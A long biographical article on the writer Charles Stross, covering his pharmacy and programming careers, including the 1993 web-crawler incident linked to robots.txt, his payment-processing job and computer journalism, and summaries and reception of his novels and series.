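# Charles Stross: pharmacist, programmer and science fiction writer

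## Pharmacy, programming and computer journalism, 1964 to 2004

Charles Stross (born in Leeds on 18 October 1964) is a British writer of science fiction and fantasy who lives in Edinburgh. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Stross, Charles*, he has written full-time since 2000 and has won three Hugo Awards for novellas. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on the Hugos each year, and the award rules define a novella as a story of 17,500 to 40,000 words. Stross previously worked as a pharmacist, then as a technical author, programmer and computer journalist.

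Nearly everything on record about those jobs comes from Stross himself. In 2009 he published a memoir on his blog, "How I got here in the end", with twelve parts and 25,000 words according to Boing Boing's *Charlie Stross's autobiography* (2009). Some of the dates had already appeared elsewhere. Locus' *Charles Stross* (2005), a profile in the science fiction trade magazine, covers his degrees and change of career, and the biography on the website of Nippon 2007, that year's World Science Fiction Convention, gives some of the same information. But authors usually supply the facts for such profiles, so the agreement mainly shows that Stross has been consistent. The 1993 web crawler incident is the only episode with a second witness.

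### Pharmacy and retraining

In the memoir, Stross says he knew from about age 12 that he wanted to be a science fiction writer. In a filmed talk for the National Library of Scotland, he wonders whether the idea came earlier, from watching his mother try to write a novel at the kitchen table when he was about six.

Stross attributes his choice of pharmacy to the state of the economy. He turned 15 in 1979, the year Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives won power. In a passage of his memoir reproduced in Futurismic's *Stross* (2009), he writes that unemployment then rose from around one million to over three million in twelve months, which he blames largely on her cuts to state-owned industry. The rise was slower than he remembers, since the official count passed three million only in January 1982, but it was steep enough to frighten a teenager with no trade. Coming from a middle-class background,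 he could expect to go to university but not to live off his parents indefinitely afterwards, and the careers teachers told him he would need some way to earn a living while he tried to write.

He was blunter in an interview with Literature & Latte, the company that makes the writing program Scrivener. He said the advisers told him that nothing he could study at university would help him become a writer, and that he should "get a real job". According to their tests, pharmacy was his next best aptitude.

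Locus dates Stross's bachelor's degree in pharmacy to 1986 and his qualification as a pharmacist to 1987. British graduates spent the year between the two in supervised practice. The Nippon 2007 biography lists London and Bradford as the places he studied, and since he later studied computing in Bradford, he must have earned the pharmacy degree in London.

He ended up running a shop, and left pharmacy after it was staked out for the second time in a month in connection with an armed robbery. His wording in the Scrivener interview doesn't make clear who was watching the shop, but according to the author biography in Books from Scotland's *Charles Stross*, he quit after "the second police stake-out". He told Literature & Latte that he "bombed out" after seven years, which must include his training, because he had time for only about two years of qualified work between 1987 and his next degree.

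By then he had another interest. He had been writing at home on a word processor, found that it lacked features he wanted, and began teaching himself to program so that he could add them. He did not get far at first. One reader copied a line about this from the memoir into a 2014 discussion on the community site MetaFilter, *When your line manager's recreational reading is the IBM Handbook* (2014): the thing he wanted was possible in BASIC, the beginners' language of the period, but he could not see how. "Not enough theory" was his diagnosis. (The reader guessed that he had been trying to write a word counter.)

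Stross took a postgraduate conversion degree in computer science, designed for graduates of other subjects, at Bradford University in 1989 and 1990. In Uses This' *Charlie Stross*, an interview about the tools he works with, he jokes that he practised pharmacy when he was "young and stupid" and went back to university when "slightly older and wiser".

### SCO and the crawler

The computing degree led to a string of jobs at software companies. According to Locus, Stross worked from then until 2000 as a programmer and technical author, a writer of manuals and other documentation. He worked in London for SCO, the Santa Cruz Operation, a Californian firm that sold a version of the Unix operating system for ordinary PCs. By 1993 he was "bored and fractious" there, according to josh (2020) in *Good bot, bad bot. How search indexing works*, an article for the search engine Mojeek. He decided to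 learn Perl, a programming language well suited to handling text, and as an exercise he wrote a web crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically by following links. Such programs were also called spiders or robots at the time.

In March 2017, Stross gave his own account of what happened in a comment under filthy light thief's MetaFilter post *Can't we talk to the humans and work together?* (2017). His crawler, websnarf, started from an address that he had written into the code. It downloaded that page, picked out the links and followed them depth-first, meaning that it followed one link, then a link from the new page, and so on, before returning to the links it had skipped. On a small site most links lead to other pages of the same site, so the crawler sent request after request to one machine. Because the starting address was fixed, every new test began with the same site.

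SCO's office had a leased line, a permanent connection, that carried 64 kilobits a second, while the company at the other end had one that carried 14.4. Stross's program could therefore take in data more than four times as fast as the company could send it, and it filled the smaller line completely. At 14.4 kilobits a second, an 18-kilobyte page takes ten seconds to send, and while a crawler requests one page after another, every other visitor has to compete with it for the line's capacity.

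A few days later, the system administrator sent an angry email. As Stross remembers it, the administrator told him that the crawler had to read a file called robots.txt in the site's top directory before fetching anything else, and skip every address that began with a path listed there. Otherwise, he would complain to Stross's boss. The administrator then turned the rule into a proper specification in about early 1994.

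Martijn Koster, a Dutch software engineer at the British company Nexor, wrote that specification. TinyFish published an imaginary interview with him whose introduction quotes a real post he wrote in 2019. In the post, he wrote that in September 1993 the logs of his scrounged Sun 4/330 server showed the same sequence of documents going out "at an enormous rate, in the order of 1 document per second".

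The two stories fit together rather well. A crawler with a fixed starting address would produce exactly that repeated sequence if its author kept restarting it. Koster (1995), in *Robots in the Web*, also reported several identical robot runs on his server, some by people testing their programs there when they should have used their own machines. Stross, by his own account, was doing this, and josh adds that the site was one of those that had taught Stross how to build a spider.

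A line of 14.4 kilobits a second can carry a document every second only if the documents average less than two kilobytes. Plain text pages in 1993 could be that short, but one of the figures may be inaccurate, or the September logs may record somebody else's crawler.

Koster certainly had trouble with more than one robot. His 1995 paper says he wrote his advice to crawler authors after "a few incidents with robots doubling the load on servers". That advice, *Guidelines for Robot Writers* (Koster, 1993), reads like a list of what had gone wrong with websnarf. It tells authors to test on local servers first and to run slowly, since one document a minute is a lot better than one a second. When Koster simulated 20 simultaneous retrievals on his own Sun, the machine slowed to a crawl within minutes. In the week he was writing the 1995 paper, a real robot crashed his server with 170 requests in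 a row.

Koster proposed the exclusion file on the web's main mailing list on 25 February 1994. His message, *Important* (Koster, 1994), does not mention Stross. It describes robots in general as one of the few aspects of the web that "cause people grief", and says that the major robot writers already favour the idea. Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) likewise says he acted after "crawlers", in the plural, were overwhelming his site.

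Accounts disagree about the date of Stross's crawl. A consultant's website, roamingpigs' *My Web Crawler Crashed a Server at Los Alamos*, puts it in early 1994 and adds, without quoting Koster, that he has called it one of the catalysts for the protocol. Stross says 1993, and the September logs and the 1993 guidelines support him. Early 1994 is probably the date of the protocol, mistakenly given to the crawl. Koster (1994) added to the confusion in *ANNOUNCE*, where he announced a revised version on 3 July 1994 and wrote that he had posted the proposal "last year", although the surviving message was then barely four months old.

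Stross also seems to have misremembered the file's name. According to Fries's *Obituary*, a mock death notice for the protocol, the file was originally called RobotsNotWanted.txt, so the first angry email is unlikely to have mentioned robots.txt.

Koster devised the robots.txt protocol, working it out over several months of 1994 with other administrators and developers, according to a history by The Verge that was reposted to a mailing list as *Robots.txt*. Stross's program, websnarf, very likely caused one of the incidents that prompted them. Stross does not claim more than this, and in his 2017 comment he credits the administrator with the idea for the file. Two other accounts go further than the evidence. Fries names websnarf as the crawler that crashed Koster's server and led to the protocol, and a 2014 MetaFilter post describes Stross as "forcing the invention of robots.txt".

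The file is simple. In the sample that Koster printed in 1995, one line addresses all robots, and the next two bar them from a directory of temporary files and a map with endless further addresses. Bandwidth was only part of the problem, because a script that always generates one more link can trap a crawler forever. A depth-first crawler like Stross's, which follows links as far down as they go before turning back, is especially easy to trap. Compliance was voluntary from the start and remained so after the protocol became a formal internet standard in 2022.

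### Edinburgh and Datacash

After leaving SCO, Stross moved to Edinburgh and began doing internet work. The 2014 MetaFilter post describes his surroundings at the time: a flat "a bit older than Texas", about seventeen computers, and a tomcat named Danny, whom Stross had to keep from short-circuiting the Scottish access point of Demon Internet, an early British internet provider.

His last job before full-time writing was at a start-up that processed card payments for online shops. The Nippon 2007 biography describes him as "head Perl mangler" at an unnamed British dot-com, which the memoir extract on Boing Boing identifies as Datacash. Books from Scotland describes him as the team's first programmer. Some of the Perl code he wrote in these years was still available in 2007 on CPAN, the language's public code archive, but was no longer maintained.

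When a customer typed a card number into a shop's website, the shop's server sent the number and the amount to a company like Datacash, which passed the request to a bank or another payment company. The shop did not know whether to send the goods until the answer, accepted or refused, came back the same way. To work with each of these partners, Datacash needed to know the partner's API, the set of commands through which one program uses another, and the partner's system had to behave as described.

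From late 1998 to the middle of 1999, one partner, KLELine, was the "uttermost bane" of Stross's life. KLELine, an e-commerce subsidiary of Bank Paribas, offered card payments over SSL, the encryption that secured web pages at the time. Some of Datacash's customers wanted it, partly because it was French. KLELine was vague about public APIs, and when Stross looked more closely at its own APIs, he found what he called "horrifying shortcuts".

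The worst problem was that the poor-quality leased line between London and Paris could fail after KLELine's servers had processed a transaction but before their reply arrived. The customer had then paid, but Datacash and the shop could not tell this apart from a request that had never reached KLELine. Sending the request again risked charging the card twice, while giving up meant the shop would not send goods the customer had paid for. Engineers usually deal with this by giving each payment a unique reference, so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat and return the first answer.

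The currency conversion was also faulty. Stross complained that KLELine chose the exchange rate more or less arbitrarily and did not use the original rate for a later refund if the rate had changed. If a customer in France bought something for £100 at ten francs to the pound and returned it when the rate was 9.5, a £100 refund would give back 950 of the 1,000 francs.

Stross says that he was "stressed out for most of two years" at Datacash, and that he wrote fiction at weekends and magazine articles to take his mind off it. In *Charles Stross on his software career* (2009), a fellow programmer who read the memoir as it came out thought the situation typical of the industry, with one overworked person maintaining a tangle of code that was meant only for a demonstration but had ended up in real use. The programmer added that the possible outcomes included "burnout, bankruptcy, or gigantic profits".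 Books from Scotland counts Datacash a success. Stross left in 2000. The same biography says he had tried to change employers "with brilliant timing", just as the dot-com bubble burst, and he turned to writing for a living.

### Computer Shopper

He had already been covering Linux and free software for *Computer Shopper*, a British monthly, since 1994. Linux is an operating system that works like Unix but costs nothing, and anyone may read, change and share its source code. Stross knew the competition from working at SCO, whose main business was selling Unix. In the 2014 MetaFilter discussion, a former SCO customer recalled that he switched his whole firm to Linux because SCO charged extra for TCP/IP, the software a computer needs to connect to the internet.

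Stross contributed to the magazine from 1994 and wrote its monthly Linux column from 1999 to 2004, according to the Nippon 2007 biography. Short accounts of his career tend to give him the column for the whole decade, but the biography is probably right, since it appeared only three years after the column ended. Its dates mean that he took on a monthly deadline at about the time KLELine was giving him the most trouble.

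Magazine work made Stross's move to full-time writing in 2000 less abrupt. According to *Locus*, he at first wrote mostly non-fiction about technology, with a growing share of fiction. He stopped writing for *Computer Shopper* in 2004 to spend more time on his novels.

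## The route to full-time fiction, 1985 to 2005

Stross had been sending out fiction for more than twenty years when he gave up the magazine column. His first story appeared in 1985, but he did not sell a novel until 2001. He told Locus in 2005 that he had written for nearly 18 years "with remarkably little success" before one publisher bought a novel, then another did, and "everything changed very quickly".

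### Dungeons & Dragons

Stross's first inventions to reach a wide public were monsters for Dungeons & Dragons, a role-playing game in which one player, the game master, runs an imaginary world for the others. He played as a teenager in a group whose members took turns as game master. Since they had all read the official book of monsters, they made up their own, and at about 15 Stross began sending his to the British games magazine *White Dwarf*. Don Turnbull, who edited its monster column, asked for longer versions for the *Fiend Folio*, a hardback collection published in 1981.

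In *Charles Stross Interview*, from about the start of 2000, Stross told Edens where the creatures came from. The githyanki are a warlike people who escaped slavery under the mind flayers, psychic monsters already in the game. He took their name from George R. R. Martin's novel *Dying of the Light*, and felt "slightly guilty" about it afterwards. Their history of slavery probably came from Larry Niven's *World of Ptavvs*. He had a fever when he invented the slaadi, the game's creatures of total chaos. He had forgotten all about the death knight, an undead warrior who became a fixture of the game's Dragonlance setting.

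He also wrote an adventure set in a ruined githyanki fortress, with 26 maps and 40,000 words of description. The British office of TSR, the game's publisher, was interested. The American office turned it down in about 1982 because it relied on rules for psychic powers that the company was playing down. The group broke up when its members went to university, and Stross never took up the game again. He had also written a novel at 16, which he promises to burn if anyone finds it, according to Nippon 2007.

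### Stories that sold and novels that did not

Stross began sending stories to *Interzone*, the main British science fiction magazine, at about 17 and continued for five years. Meanwhile, *Focus*, a magazine of the British Science Fiction Association, printed "In Search of a Fergussen Event" in August 1985. SF Encyclopedia counts that as his first published story and "The Boys", in the Winter 1987 *Interzone*, as his first professional one. Stross remembers the *Interzone* issue as December 1986, but he probably sold the story in 1986 and saw it in print some months later. He has no plans to reprint the story.

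Stross (2026) recalled in a social media post that he learned a lot from the Cassandra workshops, one-day meetings held occasionally in Northampton in the late 1980s. They followed the rules of the older Milford workshop, in which each participant criticises a story in turn while its author listens in silence and replies only at the end. One professional writer moderated, and Stross got "really good advice" from John Brunner, Bob Shaw and Ian Watson.

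Stross sold short stories steadily for a while, but not novels. The fullest account of this period is *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky* (Lebkowsky, 2003), a public question-and-answer discussion with Stross on the WELL, an early online community. He says that he wrote "long texts that looked like novels to me", but that editors disagreed because he had yet to work out plot, character development and structure.

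*Scratch Monkey*, a science fiction novel from the early 1990s, is the one book that survives from this period. No publisher took it at the time, and Stross put it on his website. NESFA Press, the publishing arm of a Massachusetts fan society, eventually published it in a volume with two essays. SF Encyclopedia dates the volume to 2010 and Locus to 2011.

His output shrank in the 1990s, when he was working for start-ups. By 1998 he had one unfinished novel, one finished novel with structural problems, and a single story sale that year, a reprint of a 1991 story. He decided he should either give up or get serious. His new target was to write and sell four stories a year, and to get into the American magazines that mattered to readers and editors. "Antibodies" and "A Colder War" both appeared in British magazines in 2000 and earned him places in the best-of-the-year anthologies.

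### Turning professional

Stross resigned from Datacash to join a local internet provider, which wanted him to set up a software division and planned to float on the stock market in May 2000. The dot-com crash came while he was working out his notice. The provider lost its backers and was taken over by another company, and his new job disappeared before he started.

In June he became a full-time freelance writer, with about 90% of his work in journalism and 10% in fiction. New Linux magazines were appearing, and a columnist with his experience could write for several of them, but they were financially risky clients. In 2001 one was going bust while it owed him "a chunk of money".

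Stross made his most important sale that year, when the American literary agent who had represented him since 2000 sold *Singularity Sky* to Ace, a New York science fiction publisher. He had mailed the novel to Tor, another New York publisher, in mid-1998, and he says in the memoir extract on Boing Boing that it sat on an editorial director's desk for eighteen months.

His agent warned him that Ace might take up to four years to publish the book, and suggested that he spend a year on a big fantasy or alternate-history series that would make money. Stross was willing, as long as he did not have to imitate the best-selling fantasy writer Robert Jordan. A series sold as fantasy could also go to Tor without a dispute, because Ace's option gave it first claim only on his next science fiction novel.

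By November 2003 Stross had sold eight novels, including four to Ace and three to Tor. He had finished five of the eight and was filing his last column for *Computer Shopper*. His move from journalism to fiction had taken three years.

Fiction was still a precarious living. In a comment quoted in *The Stross Formula* (de Marco, 2008), Stross says he signed two multi-book contracts in 2005, with publishers who each expected a book a year, because one a year "was simply not enough" to live on. By 2007 the workload had become "unexpectedly onerous". Old books earned little. In 2012 he put the royalties from *Singularity Sky* at $1,000 a year, which suggests he depended on advances for new books.

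Stross blames the long delay partly on his jobs and partly on being slow to learn to write. He thinks many writers break through in their thirties because they don't know enough about people until then. Lack of time cannot be the whole explanation, since he completed *Singularity Sky* and began his first Laundry novel while working at Datacash. *Singularity Sky*, the book that made him a professional, went unsold for about three years. By 2001 he had an agent who could sell directly to American publishers, which he had lacked in 1998. Most of his British contemporaries sold a book in Britain first and waited for an American publisher to pick it up.

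### *Singularity Sky* and *Iron Sunrise*

*Singularity Sky* (2003), a space opera, or large-scale adventure set in space, was Stross's first novel to appear as a book. He wrote *The Atrocity Archive* later, but a Scottish magazine serialised it before *Singularity Sky* was published.

One was the singularity, which the American writer Vernor Vinge described as the point when greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to people. If such minds are only decades away, a story about human naval officers in the 23rd century is hard to believe. The other was faster-than-light travel. According to relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two distant events came first if light could not have travelled from one to the other in time. A faster-than-light ship's departure and arrival are two such events, so for some observers the ship arrives before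 it leaves. With a suitable return trip, it could get home before it set out.

Stross solved both problems with one invention, the Eschaton, an artificial intelligence that emerges in the 21st century and can send information into its own past. Nine-tenths of humanity disappears overnight, and monuments carry its commandment: "Thou shalt not violate causality within my historic light cone." The Eschaton allows ordinary faster-than-light travel, but anyone who travelled back in time far enough could prevent it from ever existing, so it destroys civilisations that attempt time travel by blowing up their stars or dropping asteroids on them.

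The missing people turn up on planets scattered across 6,000 light-years. The Eschaton has sent them through wormholes that lead one year into the past for every light-year of distance. Colonists 40 light-years away therefore arrive 40 years before they left, but a radio message from them can reach Earth no earlier than the moment of their departure, so the Eschaton only just keeps within its own law.

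One of the colonies, the New Republic, has a rigid aristocracy and holds most technology at a 19th-century level. The Festival, a travelling civilisation of minds uploaded into software, arrives at one of its planets and drops telephones from orbit. It offers the inhabitants anything they want in return for something it has not heard before. Society collapses within days. The New Republic sends a fleet on a forbidden loop through time, intending it to arrive just after the Festival. An engineer secretly working for the Eschaton spoils the manoeuvre with a 16-microsecond error in the drive software, and the Festival's self-replicating machines eat the ships.

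Stross modelled the novel's voyage on that of the Russian Baltic Fleet, which sailed 18,000 miles in 1904 and 1905 and lost the battle of Tsushima to Japan. He had written most of the book before he noticed that his fleet had no enemy. In August 1997, in an Edinburgh pub, a friend suggested using the city's Festival Fringe, which brings in crowds of street performers every year, as the enemy. His memoir dates the novel to 1995 and 1996, while other accounts date its completion to 1998, perhaps because the first draft had no Festival in it.

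Stross called the novel a critique of conservatism, by which he meant the belief that most people exist to be led by an enlightened few. In 2003 he said the ending failed to tie the characters' story to the argument, and in 2010 he described the book as "quirky but not well-plotted".

In the sequel, *Iron Sunrise* (2004), somebody blows up the sun of a planet called Moscow. Moscow's defences have already launched missiles at New Dresden, which is wrongly suspected of the attack. Only Moscow's surviving ambassadors can recall them, and an assassin is killing the ambassadors one by one. Rachel Mansour, a United Nations agent from the first book, has to keep enough of them alive to recall the missiles.

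Stross had planned a third book, *Space Pirates of KPMG*, in which the New Republic's unpaid sailors turn to robbery and run into more sophisticated pirates, who would rather audit a ship's cargo and use the information to trade on the commodity markets. In 2010 he announced that he would not write it, because mistakes in *Iron Sunrise* had left the setting "broken". The Eschaton itself may have been part of the problem, since human characters stop mattering if a writer uses it too often to explain events. *Books*, a reader's collection of reviews on a University of York website, excuses the sequel's huge coincidences because the Eschaton is involved in everything.

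### "Lobsters" and *Accelerando*

While *Singularity Sky* was on its way to publication, Stross was writing about the singularity itself. "Lobsters" appeared in the American magazine *Asimov's Science Fiction* in June 2001. Its hero, Manfred Macx, makes other people rich by giving his ideas away, and they support him in gratitude. In Amsterdam he takes a call from what claims to be a Russian artificial intelligence that wants to defect. It turns out to be the uploaded nervous systems of spiny lobsters, and Manfred finds them a job running an automated factory in space.

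Stross thought the story needed a sequel. Halfway through writing it, he had the "insane idea", as he called it, of a trilogy of trilogies, with three stories for each of three generations. *Asimov's* had published all nine by December 2004, and Ace and the British publisher Orbit issued them as *Accelerando* in July and August 2005. In *Accelerando*, Stross (2005) thanks the magazine's editors, Gardner Dozois and Sheila Williams, and says the book took him five years, a personal record. He told *Locus* that he would starve if he wrote all his novels that way.

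*Accelerando* is a fix-up, a novel assembled from stories first published separately. Stross joked that it was officially not one, because the publisher Ace was "institutionally allergic" to them. He estimated that the novel differs from the magazine versions by about 10%. He corrected some serious plot inconsistencies and cut repeated explanations that a single volume did not need.

The first three stories follow Manfred through his marriage to Pamela, their divorce, and a mugging in Edinburgh in which he loses the wearable computers that hold much of his memory. The next three follow their daughter, Amber. As a teenager she escapes her mother by selling herself into slavery to a shell company and joins a mining ship bound for Jupiter. Later she and 62 others upload themselves into a spacecraft the size of a drinks can and travel three light-years to an alien communications router. The network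 beyond it leads to the ruins of a civilisation whose builders have gone, leaving behind predatory, living corporations.

The travellers return bankrupt and meet Sirhan, the son of the Amber who stayed at home and died. The inner solar system now belongs to the "Vile Offspring", minds descended from humanity that run an economy no human can understand. The family lives on a habitat floating in Saturn's atmosphere. Amber stands for election on a plan to evacuate and loses, but the lobsters offer passage to those who want to leave. The last story takes place centuries later, among the refugees around another star.

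Stross measured time with a clock borrowed from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, based on the solar system's computing power divided by its mass, in millions of instructions per second per kilogram. The mass hardly changes, so the figure rises as machines turn matter into computers, and each tenfold increase is one tick of the clock. By the end, much of the solar system has become what Fourmilab's *Books by Stross, Charles* calls "computronium", matter engineered to do as much computing as its mass and energy supply allow. It forms shells around the sun and is powered by sunlight.

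A human writer cannot describe minds that are by definition beyond human understanding, and Stross mostly does not try. He follows the people who are falling behind and shows the new minds through evictions, debts and missing planets. *Books* notes that the early chapters contain more technical detail than the later ones, where the technology is too far from anything in the present to describe as closely.

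Stross has traced the stories to his experience as a programmer at a fast-growing company during the dot-com boom. The influence shows in the plots, where characters fight with shell companies and lawsuits more often than with weapons. Manfred's generosity with ideas resembles that of the free software movement, which Stross was covering for *Computer Shopper*. Even the family's robot cat, Aineko, began as a commercial product, and Stross (2003) says in *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky* that he adapted its name from Aibo, Sony's robot dog.

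In a 2013 blog post, Stross wrote that *Accelerando* only looks like a techno-optimist novel. He wrote that most of humanity dies in the background, and that the cat, Aineko, is a vast, calculating intelligence that uses a furry body because people are easier to manipulate when they think they are dealing with a pet.

He was blunter in May 2026, when he posted as cstross on the technology forum Hacker News. He wrote that nobody should ever call the book "techno-optimistic or pro-AI", since by the end "our entire species is extinct" and exists only as simulations or memories in something arguably not alive. This claim is stronger than his 2013 one, and it depends on what counts as a person. The characters in the last story talk, quarrel and raise children, and they believe that they are Manfred and Amber. If a copy of a mind continues the original, some of humanity survives.

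In the same comment, he corrected a reader who had dated a passage from "Lobsters" to 2005. He said he had written it in 1998, when the direction of events was already obvious. The true date may be a little later, since he told Edens in about early 2000 that he had gone back to short stories only "last May". He also told Edens that he was working on a series set in a near but "rather surreal" future, and that he would say no more about it until he had sold some of it.

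## The novels, the series and the Hugo Awards

When *Accelerando* came out in 2005, Stross already had two longer series under way. The year before, he had published *The Atrocity Archives*, about a secret British agency that fights monsters, and *The Family Trade*, about a clan of smugglers who walk between parallel worlds. He finished the smugglers' story in 2021 and that of the agency's main characters in January 2026. In the meantime he wrote two police novels, two novels about robots and a few standalone books, and won three Hugos.

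### The Laundry Files

The Laundry is a fictional British government department that deals with supernatural threats. In its world, magic is a branch of mathematics. Certain computations attract beings from other universes, so a programmer with the right equations can summon a monster, even by accident.

Stross began the first book in the summer of 1999, while he waited to hear from the editor who had *Singularity Sky*. In *How The Laundry Files Got Published* (Stross, 2017), he says he was tired of the far future and wanted some light relief. He drew on two earlier works. In "A Colder War", the superpowers of the 1980s were armed with the monsters of H. P. Lovecraft, the American horror writer whose ancient gods care nothing for humanity. That story was too bleak to expand into a novel. The other work was a failed thriller from earlier in the 1990s about a British agency that protected the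 public from dangerous mathematical discoveries. He combined the monsters and the agency, borrowed the atmosphere of Len Deighton's spy novels, and added "an incongruous protagonist".

The protagonist, Bob Howard, is a computer technician. In the discussion that Lebkowsky hosted, Stross said the book has a hero from Neal Stephenson, an American novelist popular with programmers, working for an intelligence agency designed by Deighton.

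*The Atrocity Archive*, the short novel that fills most of the volume, opens as a spy story, with Bob breaking into an office at night to get a researcher's files. The researcher is close to rediscovering a theorem that the government has suppressed because using it may let something in. His hard disk serves the same purpose as the forbidden books that ruin Lovecraft's characters. Later, Bob travels to a dead universe where Nazis summoned a creature that drained the heat from their world. Between missions he has to write petty reports for petty officials, a contrast that Bureau 42's *The Atrocity Archives* calls "a wonderfully resonant premise".

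The spying, the horror and the office comedy all follow from the idea that magic is computation. The state cannot lock a theorem in a safe like the secrets in an ordinary spy novel, because anybody with a home computer may stumble on it. The Laundry therefore gives people who find out too much a job they are not allowed to refuse. Bob got his after code he wrote nearly destroyed Wolverhampton. Recruiting this way fills the department with staff it has little use for and managers to supervise them.

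Stross had worked in offices like this, and he wrote the novel while he was at Datacash. Bob's full initials, BOFH, are a joke for computer staff. They also stand for "bastard operator from hell", the vindictive system administrator in a series of comic stories that had circulated online for years.

In an afterword, "Inside the Fear Factory", Stross argues that Lovecraft wrote spy thrillers and Deighton wrote horror. The argument has some merit. The narrator of Lovecraft's "The Call of Cthulhu" pieces the truth together from a dead man's papers and newspaper cuttings, much as an intelligence analyst would, and Deighton's spies do routine office work under the threat of nuclear war.

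Stross's agent thought the mixture impossible to sell in 2001. *Spectrum SF*, a small Scottish magazine, serialised the novel and then folded. Marty Halpern, an editor at the American small press Golden Gryphon, asked Stross for a Lovecraftian novella and got the novel instead, but found it too short for a book. To fill the remaining pages, Stross wrote the novella "The Concrete Jungle", which won him his first Hugo. In it, Bob goes to Milton Keynes to count the town's famous concrete cows, finds one too many, and discovers that software in the security cameras can turn living things to stone.

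Reviewers liked the ideas better than the way Stross delivered them. Bureau 42 thought too many explanations weighed down the novel and preferred the novella, which puts much of its background into entertaining reports of past horrors. RogerBW (2016), in *The Atrocity Archives, Charles Stross*, complained that the characters did not have very distinctive voices and that they lectured "on the slightest provocation", but thought the content of the lectures was great.

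Each of the first four books imitates a different spy writer: Deighton in the first, Ian Fleming in *The Jennifer Morgue* (2006), Anthony Price in *The Fuller Memorandum* (2010), and Peter O'Donnell, the creator of Modesty Blaise, in *The Apocalypse Codex* (2012). The next three put standard fantasy characters into the same bureaucratic setting: vampires in *The Rhesus Chart* (2014), superheroes in *The Annihilation Score* (2015), and elves who invade from another world in *The Nightmare Stacks* (2016).

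A larger disaster, code-named CASE NIGHTMARE GREEN, is building behind these plots. The level of magic in the world is rising, and SF Encyclopedia compares its effects to climate change. In *The Delirium Brief* (2017) the public has learned that the Laundry exists, and ministers care more about opinion polls than about the coming apocalypse. By *The Labyrinth Index* (2018) an ancient god is prime minister. The *Series Retrospective* (2026) from In Common quotes a complaint in the book that "there haven't been enough human sacrifices of late". The prime minister's agents go to the United States to find the president, whom the American public has been made to forget.

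Russell Letson, who has reviewed many of the books for *Locus*, says in *Russell Letson Reviews Quantum of Nightmares by Charles Stross* (2022) that he first took the series for light entertainment and needed time to see its "genuinely nightmarish side". The books also changed. Blue Book Balloon's *The Regicide Report by Charles Stross* (2026) traces them from spy pastiche through classic monsters to "pretty scathing criticism" of British politics.

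*Dead Lies Dreaming* (2020), *Quantum of Nightmares* (2022) and *Season of Skulls* (2023) take place under the god's government, which calls itself the New Management. They have a new cast. The prime minister is the only character from the earlier books who appears in *Dead Lies Dreaming*, and only marginally. *Season of Skulls* combines Lovecraft with Regency gothic romance, a form Stross wanted to try, according to *Russell Letson Reviews Season of Skulls by Charles Stross* (Letson, 2023).

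Stross had planned the trilogy as a separate successor series, but it reached many readers as part of the Laundry Files. In *Crib sheet* (Stross, 2026), he calls the result a "marketing train-wreck" and blames mix-ups at the publishers during the Covid pandemic.

*A Conventional Boy* (2025) goes back to 1984, when its hero, Derek Reilly, is playing Dungeons & Dragons with his friends. The Laundry, caught up in the moral panic of the time, mistakes the game for real occult activity. Stross himself invented monsters for Dungeons & Dragons as a teenager. Letson (2024), in *A Conventional Boy by Charles Stross*, reads the book as a homage to tabletop gaming and to nerds in general. Stross had meant it to be one of the series' shorter pieces, but it ran longer than he planned.

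The main story ends with *The Regicide Report*, which Orbit and Tor.com published on 27 January 2026. According to a description by the bookshop Past Forward, Elizabeth II has built up magical power from the belief of her subjects across the Commonwealth. This makes her a threat to the prime minister, and a faction inside the Laundry that wants to depose him sends an assassin after her. Bob and his wife, Mo O'Brien, must reluctantly protect her.

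The novel takes place between about March and May 2015, before the New Management books. In a blog post, *The Regicide Report* (Stross, 2026), Stross dates the start of that trilogy to about November 2015, some six months later, but in his crib sheet he puts the gap at 18 months.

He calls the book the last Bob and Mo novel but does not rule out others with a new cast, if publishers want them.

### How many Laundry books there are

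Stross published nine Laundry books between 2004 and 2018, the total their editor gives in *A Recap of Charles Stross's Laundry Files Series* (Halpern, 2018). *The Regicide Report* brings the total to ten, the figure In Common gives. Including *A Conventional Boy* makes 11, the number Stross used when he announced *The Regicide Report* as the 11th and final book in the main series. The three New Management novels bring the total to 14, and the database FictionDB lists 19 because it includes five stories and novellas.

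Stross's crib sheet gives a lower figure, nine, for the main story alone. That figure excludes *A Conventional Boy*, the shorter works and the New Management, but ten novels remain, so he probably forgot to add the newest one.

American readers cannot buy a matching set of the series because it has had three US publishers. *The Jennifer Morgue* sold nearly twice as many copies as *The Atrocity Archives*, and by the third book the likely print run was too big for the first publisher, Golden Gryphon. Ace took over the series but dropped it in early 2016, after its parent company, Penguin, merged with Random House. Publishers seldom pick up a series that a rival has dropped, because the usual reason is falling sales, but Tor took this one because its sales were still sound. In Britain, Orbit has published every volume, and Stross estimates that a full set of its paperbacks is more than a foot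 thick.

### The Merchant Princes

In *The Family Trade*, Miriam Beckstein, a Boston business journalist, discovers that she can move to a parallel world by staring at a knotwork pattern in a locket. Her lost relatives, the Clan, have the same ability. They come from a version of North America that never got beyond the Middle Ages, and they have grown rich by travelling between the two worlds.

Stross works out what such people could sell. They can take only what they can carry, so the goods have to be light and valuable. Drugs are ideal, because the Clan can move them across its own world, where American police can't follow, and bring them back into the United States near the buyer. At home the Clan's best product is fast communication, since a message that would take weeks on horseback can cross the continent by plane in the United States. This trade makes a few families very wealthy but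 brings the peasants no new industry or skills. Ideas weigh nothing, so when Miriam finds a third world with roughly Victorian technology, she brings inventions that she can patent there.

Crooked Timber, a blog run by academics, held an online seminar on Stross's work. In it, the economist Paul Krugman wrote about the series as a thought experiment in development economics, and Maria Farrell wrote that Stross has "more ideas than is probably healthy for one man".

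Tor sold the books as fantasy, which avoided a dispute with Ace and was plausible because the heroine has a magic locket and a family of feudal nobles. Christian Sauvé, reviewing *The Family Trade*, saw a deliberate attempt to reach new readers, and pointed to a post on Stross's blog about "cold-bloodedly designing a fantasy series". The fantasy label fits less well as the series goes on, because technology matters more with each volume. In *The Trade of Queens* (2010), the conflict between the Clan and the United States ends in nuclear war.

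Stross had planned long books, but Tor wanted shorter ones and split the first in two. He later revised the six volumes and combined them into three, which Tor's British branch published in 2013. The software developer Tim Bray, in *Stross' (unfinished) Merchant Princes* (2014), found these good enough to keep him awake, but complained that a huge number of plotlines were "left dangling".

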